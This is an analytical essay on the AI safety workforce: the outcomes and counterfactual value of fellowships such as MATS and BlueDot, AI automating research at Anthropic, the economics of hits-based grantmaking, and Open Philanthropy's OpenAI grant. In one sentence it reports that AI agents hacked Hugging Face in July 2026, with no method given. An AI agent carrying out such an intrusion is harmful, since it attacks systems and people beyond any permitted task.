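AI safety has plenty of beginners. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) projects that 2,000–2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships that year, and reports that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. By comparison, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that over a thousand people worked full-time on reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2025, up from a few dozen in 2017.

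The shortage is mostly of experienced people. MATS Research, which runs one of the largest fellowships, interviewed 23 employers, research leaders and funders in late 2025 and found that many organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so they hired only people who could work almost alone. Research managers, senior operations staff and people who understand both AI and government also seem hard to find. Yet 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and around 300 fellows in all other kinds of work combined.

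### What training programmes report

MATS began as a part-time project by Stanford students. It had about 446 alumni when its co-director, Ryan Kidd, appeared on The Cognitive Revolution episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. The table compares its results with those of other programmes.

| Programme | People counted | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Alumni from before 2025 | 80% went on to work on AI safety, and 10% founded an organisation |
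| Nine fellowships, including MATS | More than 600 alumni | About 80% work in AI safety, most of them at non-profits |
| MATS's spring 2024 extension | Probably about 18 people | 61% worked full-time on AI safety within five months, and 17% had no job |
| BlueDot Impact's courses | More than 7,000 people | Nearly 1,000 have full-time jobs in AI safety |

The second row comes from *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. Its author classified their jobs quickly, with help from AI, and treats the result as a rough guide. The third row comes from *MATS spring 2024 extension retrospective*. BlueDot's figure is probably based on a broad definition of an AI safety job, because under a narrow one its former students would make up most of the field.

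When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 of the 123 respondents credited the programme with better research skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills add to what the field can do. A stronger CV may only put one applicant ahead of another, though it can also save an employer time.

### What alumni would have done anyway

None of these shares measures counterfactual impact, because the programmes choose people who are already able and interested. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People this interested might well have found another way into the field.

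In the same survey of alumni, reported in *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 10% said the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. In answer to another question, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure combines two very different degrees of confidence, and fewer than half of the alumni replied.

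In a wider survey of the field in 2023, 60% of the 329 respondents named a programme funded by Coefficient Giving among the four biggest influences on their careers, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. But Coefficient Giving ran the survey itself and found some respondents through organisations that do this kind of training. The respondents were also already in the field or likely to enter it, so the survey can't show how many others took the same courses and then did something else.

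Nearly 1,000 people joined the field after taking BlueDot's courses. To estimate BlueDot's impact, 80,000 Hours supposes that the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join. On that assumption, 909 of them (1,000 ÷ 1.1) would have joined anyway, and BlueDot added 91. Nobody has measured that percentage, and the estimate depends almost entirely on it. If the courses made people 50% more likely to join, BlueDot added 333, and if only 1%, it added ten.

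A comparison group would provide the missing number. The most reliable method is to choose at random among applicants who seem about equally good, then follow both those accepted and those rejected. An easier one is to follow applicants who narrowly missed a place. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. It made about 120 offers and put about 63 others on a waiting list, according to MATS (2026).

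People on either side of the admission cutoff are probably quite similar. In three earlier rounds, the information in applications explained only 8–34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test predicted who would get in but not how well they would do.

Suppose that 18 months later, 80% of the 120 people with offers and 60% of the 63 on the waiting list work in AI safety. That is 96 alumni working in the field, but 72 of them would probably be doing so without the programme, so its estimated effect is 24 extra people. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 41. Several programmes would have to pool their data to detect a smaller effect.

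Some of the people on the waiting list will join another fellowship, so the comparison would show how much better MATS is than the next-best option rather than nothing. It would also reveal little about the strongest applicants, who may achieve the most but are the most likely to succeed without help. Even so, it would be far better than asking alumni to guess. Seventeen programmes, including MATS and BlueDot, have published no such comparison, although they have the names of the people they rejected.

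Judging a programme's effect also requires information from employers, because even an alumnus whom the programme brought into the field may be replaceable in the job they take. Funders could pay for a short survey of hiring managers about their next-best candidates.

### Movement between small organisations, companies and government

People often move between these groups. Gabriel Wu led a student AI safety group at Harvard, had contact with several non-profits and then joined OpenAI to work on alignment. Neel Nanda expected to go into finance, but a call with 80,000 Hours gave him a clearer idea of what AI safety work involved. After several internships he joined Anthropic, and he now works at Google DeepMind.

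Frontier companies also train people themselves. An unofficial guide, *Anthropic fellows program 2026*, says that more than 40% of the first group of Anthropic's fellows joined the company full-time. By contrast, most people in MATS's spring 2024 extension had wanted to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. MATS Research adds that these companies usually hire their own engineers to put safety research into products.

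Some people move the other way. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists a former Google software engineer who now does safety research. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists a student who previously worked with the non-profit Redwood Research, is now testing models with staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, and will go to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute next. *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, from the think tank IAPS, lists a fellow who works on the US Marine Corps' safe use of autonomous aircraft.

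These examples show that people can move in every direction, but not how many do. The study's author estimated that about 30 alumni of the nine fellowships, or 4.5%, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. There seems to be no comparable count of people leaving frontier companies for government or small organisations.

### Two readings of a move to a frontier company

Suppose someone the group trained joins a frontier company. She might persuade her colleagues to make its assistant show officials the best counterargument by default, which would reach far more officials than the group's tool could. Or she might spend three years making an agent better at deciding cases without officials. The group could count either job as a success in its annual report.

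According to MATS's career data, about eight alumni work in safety for each one who works on making AI more capable. At that ratio, the programme does harm overall only if the average capabilities worker does more than eight times as much harm as the average safety worker does good. One view within MATS is that capabilities workers do much less harm than that, because so many people already work on capabilities that one more hardly matters.

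That view is easier to accept if the two kinds of work are separate. Learning from human feedback began as safety research and also made chatbots more useful, so you can't tell from someone's job title which kind of work they are doing. A safety researcher who fixes the last serious fault in an agent may let the developer sell it sooner.

Staff letters and departures offer some evidence that people bring norms into the companies they join. A larger share of Anthropic's staff than of Google DeepMind's signed the July letter on pacing AI. But Anthropic may attract people who already hold such views, and nobody has counted how many signatories had trained at small organisations. Jacob Coxon's resignation probably hastened the push for reform by weeks at most.

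Employees also have little formal power. Anthropic says in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it will give employees shares that carry votes only on limited matters. A single share controlled by the co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most questions that go to stockholders. A trust of outside experts can choose a majority of the directors, though Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

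Anthropic's plans are the strongest evidence for the labour reading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. So people who joined Anthropic because they worried about AI may be helping to automate their own field. Yet Anthropic delayed training its next model and promised to give outside evaluators access. On this evidence, safety-minded staff seem to have made frontier companies more careful about how they build agents, but not to have persuaded them to build something else.

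### The value of people as AI does more research

Scarce researchers may soon matter much less, judging by Anthropic's figures for 2026. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. But METR's estimate for October was that progress had only about doubled in speed, so writing code was evidently not the only thing holding the researchers back.

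Anthropic has also measured how much of its research and development is led by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company took about 15,000 tasks from its July records. Claude investigated how people did each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part on a six-level scale, from no AI to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises.

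By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90%, but did none of the measured work entirely on its own. A person might have rated the tasks differently, but such a large increase in six months is hard to explain by rating errors alone.

How AI changes a researcher's value depends on which work people still do. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours, including 100 spent choosing what to study and judging the results. If AI does the other 900, a researcher with good judgement can direct ten projects in the time one used to take. But if the company only has enough computing power for the same number of projects as before, it needs a tenth as many researchers. It could then more easily do without most of them, though a few would become more valuable.

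Judgement may not stay scarce for long, either. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes another Anthropic experiment, in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research. Its choice matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that AI systems reproduced about 20% of published results on one test in 2024 and reached the test's limit fifteen months later.

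Automation would also weaken staff protests. A company has good reason to listen to researchers it can't replace, but less reason once it needs only a tenth of them. The researchers who still direct the work might gain influence, but they would be a much smaller and probably more senior group.

Before Claude's share of research rose so quickly, employers had already told MATS Research that they expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years. A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* predicts that perhaps half of the people entering AI safety in the coming year will never catch up with AI at research. Another reader replies that people in this field do most of their good through other work, such as explaining the risks to policymakers. The author has seen many newcomers do useful work within a year.

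Government jobs are likely to keep their value for longer than research jobs, because an official's legal authority to approve a contract does not depend on being better than a machine at analysis. Teaching such an official to test an argument analyser would still be useful after AI has learned to write the test.

### Whether to fund training now

The cost of training matters more when trainees may have only a few years to use what they learn. According to the unofficial guide, Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week for four months and provides about $15,000 of computing a month, which comes to roughly $127,000 per fellow. At that rate, a $1 million grant would train about eight people, not counting payments to mentors. If the programme raises the share who enter the field by 20 percentage points, as in the MATS example, the grant adds 1.6 people to the field.

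The same grant could pay the ten-person group for a year. To match those ten person-years of work, each of the 1.6 extra people would have to stay in the field for just over six years, with somebody else paying their salaries. If a course cost $20,000 a person and had the same effect on each trainee, the grant would train fifty people and add ten to the field, who would match the group's work in one year. A fellowship that costs as much as Anthropic's is therefore hard to justify for beginners who will mostly run experiments, unless it has a much larger effect or the funder expects research jobs to last.

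The case is better for short courses for people who already hold useful posts, such as officials who buy software, and for training experienced researchers to supervise others. A funder can also make a grant conditional on following up applicants who narrowly missed a place. It should ask what alumni are working on as well as who employs them, because a job in AI safety may consist of making autonomous agents reliable enough to replace officials.

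## Betting on rare large successes

The calculations so far mostly concern typical grants, but a funder may not care how a typical grant turns out. If one project in a hundred achieves something enormous, it can justify the money spent on the other ninety-nine. Hits-based funding means backing many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few will succeed on that scale.

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for betting on rare large successes in a 2016 essay, while running Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. He compared two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 early deaths. The other would have a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The expected number is 500 in both cases, so he considered the grants equally good.

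Karnofsky thought the best opportunities for philanthropists would often be risky ones. Philanthropists don't need to make a profit or win over a wide audience, so they can support ideas that seem strange or take decades to work. They can rely on a few big successes, as venture capitalists already do. He pointed to the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, often said to have saved over a billion people from starvation. He also cited Katharine McCormick, whom one history names as the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Another example was the conservative donors who spent heavily on changing the American legal profession, with no way of knowing whether it would work.

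The funders in these examples probably differed in how replaceable they were. Norman Borlaug did some of the crop research, and others might have made his discoveries some years later. McCormick's money was harder to replace, because contraception was so controversial that the government and other donors stayed away.

Karnofsky argued that a funder looking for hits shouldn't insist on strong evidence, expert agreement or a high chance of success, since ideas with all three usually have money already. It should study a field deeply and ask how much good the best plausible outcome would do and how much harm the worst would. It should leave decisions to a few well-informed people and back strong leaders with few conditions. It should also hesitate to fund anything that would suit another funder, because the grant may only provide the money slightly sooner, or may support something the other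 funder rejected for good reasons.

### What the successes have to be worth

The ten-person group's backers can reply to the sceptic by appealing to hits-based funding. Even if others would have done what most small projects do, a portfolio is worth funding if a few of its projects are large successes that nobody else would have produced. The reply is incomplete, because those successes have to be large after subtracting what others would have achieved.

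Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $1 million. Ninety-eight achieve nothing, and two produce benefits worth $500 million each. The gross value is $1 billion, ten times what the funder spent.

| Share that others would have delivered anyway | Value that remains | Result after spending $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1 billion | Gain of $900 million |
| 80% | $200 million | Gain of $100 million |
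| 90% | $100 million | Break-even |
| 95% | $50 million | Loss of $50 million |

The break-even share, meaning the share of the value that others would have supplied anyway, is 1 − (cost ÷ gross value), or 1 − 100/1,000 = 90%. If each success produces its benefits evenly over ten years, this corresponds to others delivering an equally good substitute only one year later. With a lag of six months, the share is 95% and the portfolio loses money.

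Obvious large opportunities attract rivals, and the evidence on multiple discovery suggests that important ideas are rediscovered more often. So the largest successes may not add the most beyond what others would have done. Suppose one success is worth $900 million, of which others would have delivered 95%, and another is worth $100 million, of which they would have delivered 20%. The first adds $45 million and the second adds $80 million. A funder that looked only at gross value would spend its next round searching for more projects like the first.

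Small funders also need luck. If each grant has an independent 2% chance of a large success, a funder that makes 100 grants has a 13% chance of no large successes. Coefficient Giving's call for reasoning tools could have paid for about ten $1 million grants, and a funder that makes ten grants has an 82% chance of none. Its grants could still be a good bet, but it would learn very little from its own results about whether they were.

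### Finding projects that others overlook

Four signs suggest that nobody else would soon produce a success. None of them makes success itself more likely.

- The work has no commercial buyer, so companies have little reason to race for it.
- It uses unfashionable methods. The danger is that the methods may be unfashionable because they don't work, so the funder needs to understand why experts avoid them.
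- It has to be ready for a short critical period, which a slightly later rival would miss.
- The people doing it have access that others lack, such as a ministry's trust or its records of past decisions.

The ten-person group's software does poorly on the second sign, because anyone can fine-tune a language model. The group's strongest point is probably the access it would have if a ministry let it follow up on past decisions.

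Funders can also miss a project because they are busy. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists eleven funders, and those that give a figure expect to spend a total of about $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving accounts for about $1 billion of that. It has roughly 70 staff working on AI safety, so it has to place about $14 million per person, which leaves little time for a grant of a few thousand dollars. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving had to close one of its calls for proposals because of a shift towards work that needs more staff time per dollar.

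Rich funders may also wait for one another to pay, each hoping to keep its own money. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) calls this "funder chicken". A project can therefore go without support because every funder thinks its own contribution is replaceable.

Manifund runs a platform where individuals called regrantors give away other people's money. Its *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) describes some of the regrantors' most successful AI grants. The table gives the evidence on whether other funders would have overlooked five of these grants.

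| Grant | Signs that others would have overlooked it | Signs that they would not |
|---|---|---|
| Rob Long's research on AI consciousness, $7,200 (2023) | An unfashionable subject and no obvious buyer | He was already a leading expert with links to AI companies |
| Timaeus, which studies how abilities form inside models, $143,000 (2023) | Its first funding, for an unusual approach | Another fund gave it $455,000 within months |
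| WMDP, a test of models' knowledge of weapons and hacking, $190,000 (2024) | A PhD student and an undergraduate were leading it | Paying experts to write questions is a conventional method |
| ChinaTalk, which reports on China and technology, $38,000 (2023–24) | Its first outside funding, and its founder had rare expertise | It was already running part-time |
| Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, $335,000 (2023) | Few groups did this work | Other funders had already given $2 million |

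Long's grant fits the signs best. It paid for him to spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluation of a frontier model, Claude Opus 4. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". Grantees have reasons to be polite, but the grant was small enough to be worthwhile even if it made little difference. If Eleos does $2 million more good than it costs, raising the chance that it would exist by 0.4 percentage points was enough to justify the grant.

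Apollo fits the pattern least well. It was clearly a success, since it grew from eight people to around forty and tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. But Manifund admits that this grant is less exciting than some of the others because Apollo had already received so much money.

Timaeus is the most instructive case because Manifund has estimated what its early funding is now worth. In June 2026, Timaeus announced it was merging into Resolution, a new organisation to which Coefficient Giving gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant. Manifund credits Timaeus with a fifth of that, $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. By this estimate, the regrantors' $143,000 is now worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the whole regranting programme cost.

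That figure counts a later grant as profit. Coefficient Giving could have spent the $160 million on something else, and nobody knows yet how much good it will do. The figure also doesn't subtract what other funders would have done. The founder of Timaeus said the early money let the team start "months earlier". If that means three of the 34 months between the first grant and the merger, the regrantors were responsible for about 9% of the work, and the 53-fold return falls to less than fivefold. That would still be a very good grant, if the $7.6 million were a fair measure of its value. The return would be higher if, without the early money, the founders would have taken other jobs instead of waiting.

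Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, makes a stronger claim about Redwood Research, a safety organisation that Coefficient Giving helped to start. After AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood was one of two main groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) quotes Berger as saying that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". That is plausible, because no company had much reason to fund an independent critic years in advance, and the investigation could not wait for one to form. But Berger's claim is about philanthropy as a whole, and another donor might have supported Redwood if Coefficient Giving had not.

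That will probably happen more often as the field gets richer. Smith cites an estimate that Anthropic and OpenAI's planned stock-market listings could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Fashionable projects would then have many more possible backers, but strange ones might still have only a few.

### Hindsight and missing failures

All these examples are successes, so readers cannot tell from them how many failed projects also seemed overlooked at the start. Manifund asked Claude to rank its past grants and used six of the top eight as its examples. Manifund argues that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". The arithmetic is right, since one sufficiently valuable grant can cover the cost of every failure, but the argument works only if somebody has measured that grant's counterfactual value and none of the other grants did serious harm.

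Hindsight makes the first of these especially hard. Once an AI company has commissioned a welfare evaluation, paying a philosopher to think about AI consciousness looks farsighted, and people forget how many equally odd ideas went nowhere. Smith also quotes Berger saying that his organisation's early AI bets "look quite prescient". He may be right, but he is judging his own organisation's bets after seeing which mattered. A funder can guard against hindsight by writing down, before it pays, how likely it thinks success is and who else might do the work.

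In December 2016, *How many hits does hits-based giving get* proposed a systematic study of the results of Open Philanthropy's grants and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. The closest thing to such a study for AI is a review of the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports individuals and new projects. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched for public evidence of what 23 grants had achieved after about two years.

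| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

At least 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or exceeded expectations. If the six grants with unknown outcomes also did, the share would be 74%. Those six received 36% of the money. Sempere at first suspected that they had failed, but after following up on some of them found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

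These ratings are weak evidence about hits, because a grant can beat modest expectations without being a huge success. One of the two grants Sempere discusses publicly was $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but Sempere thought the value depended on whether those viewers became researchers or donors, which nobody had measured. Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters, so he would probably have made some of the videos without the grant.

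Sempere also found that people who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better. This makes replaceable grants harder to avoid, because the safest applicants have often been doing the work unpaid, and some would have continued without the money.

Sempere kept most of the individual assessments private, because a harsh and possibly mistaken public verdict could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. Many grantees also want privacy. In the fund's report on the 327 grants it paid between January 2022 and April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues note that 52 grantees asked to be left out of the public record. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, left out another 13 and made 25 anonymous. The *AI safety funder bulletin* says the fund has not published such a report for a long time.

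The reviews from 2025 and 2026 are no better. Manifund chose which of its own grants to present as successes, Berger's review was an interview, and no major AI funder seems to have published an independent review of its whole portfolio, including failures. Manifund does list all its regrants publicly, so an outsider could start a review there. Funders that worry about embarrassing people could publish totals, as Sempere did.

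In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Berger accepts that hits-based grants offer few chances to learn and adjust, but he thinks their potential can more than make up for this. He used to avoid grants of moderate risk but now believes some do just as well. For a small funder that will probably never see a hit, a project that produces results within a year has the further advantage of showing what to fund next.

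### When a success does harm

A failed grant usually costs only its budget, but one that succeeds at something harmful can do far more damage. Suppose one of the 98 failures in the portfolio had instead caused $500 million of harm, 80% of which would have happened anyway. Its counterfactual harm would be $100 million, enough to wipe out the portfolio's entire gain in the row where others would have delivered 80% of the benefits.

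People most often accuse Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI of this. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years. Karnofsky also joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee work on safety and governance. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger partnership. It expected most of the benefit to come from influencing OpenAI's decisions rather than from the money.

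Open Philanthropy's forecast when it made the grant was excellent. It predicted that OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years. But a funder can correctly pick an organisation that becomes important and still make the world worse. Although Karnofsky's essay recommended considering the worst plausible case, the published reasoning for the grant did not discuss whether the money might speed up dangerous AI.

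It did disclose some unusually close relationships. Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who also advised Open Philanthropy, and he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In his essay, he had argued that a funder looking for hits would lose some of its best ideas if it didn't take advice from friends, though he admitted that such ties made it harder to be objective.

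OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a conflict of interest, after Daniela Amodei helped found Anthropic. In November 2023 the board, which by then included the former Open Philanthropy analyst Helen Toner, dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

Critics argue that the grant helped start a race, gave OpenAI a reputation for safety it had not earned, and encouraged people who worried about AI to work there. The grant's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of OpenAI's expenses in 2017. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of roughly $32 million.

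Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, replies that its grant to OpenAI was replaceable. He sees effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without it. He thinks OpenAI would instead most likely have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm sooner, or that its first donors might have given more.

Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but did not accept that OpenAI had been bad for the world, partly because he thought a company in its place would have cared less about the risks. He also said that judging OpenAI was different from judging the grant, since the grant was largely meant to secure a role in OpenAI's early decisions.

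Moskovitz's defence is fairly convincing about the money, since OpenAI had wealthy backers and would soon attract investors. But then Open Philanthropy cannot take credit for what the money paid for, and the case for the grant rests almost entirely on the board seat, which gave it access that other funders lacked. Open Philanthropy planned to ask after three years whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI, but it does not seem to have published an answer. Moskovitz has said that legal restrictions may limit what anyone can disclose. The seat may have helped in ways that outsiders can't see, but the directors' best-known attempt to use their authority failed.

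The grant's effect on who joined OpenAI is the hardest part to judge. Some of its defenders think that researchers who went there because they worried about AI affected its progress far more than the $30 million did. Many of them would have gone without the grant, and nobody has counted how many it persuaded. But if it persuaded even a few strong researchers, their work could have had a larger effect than the money, for good or ill.
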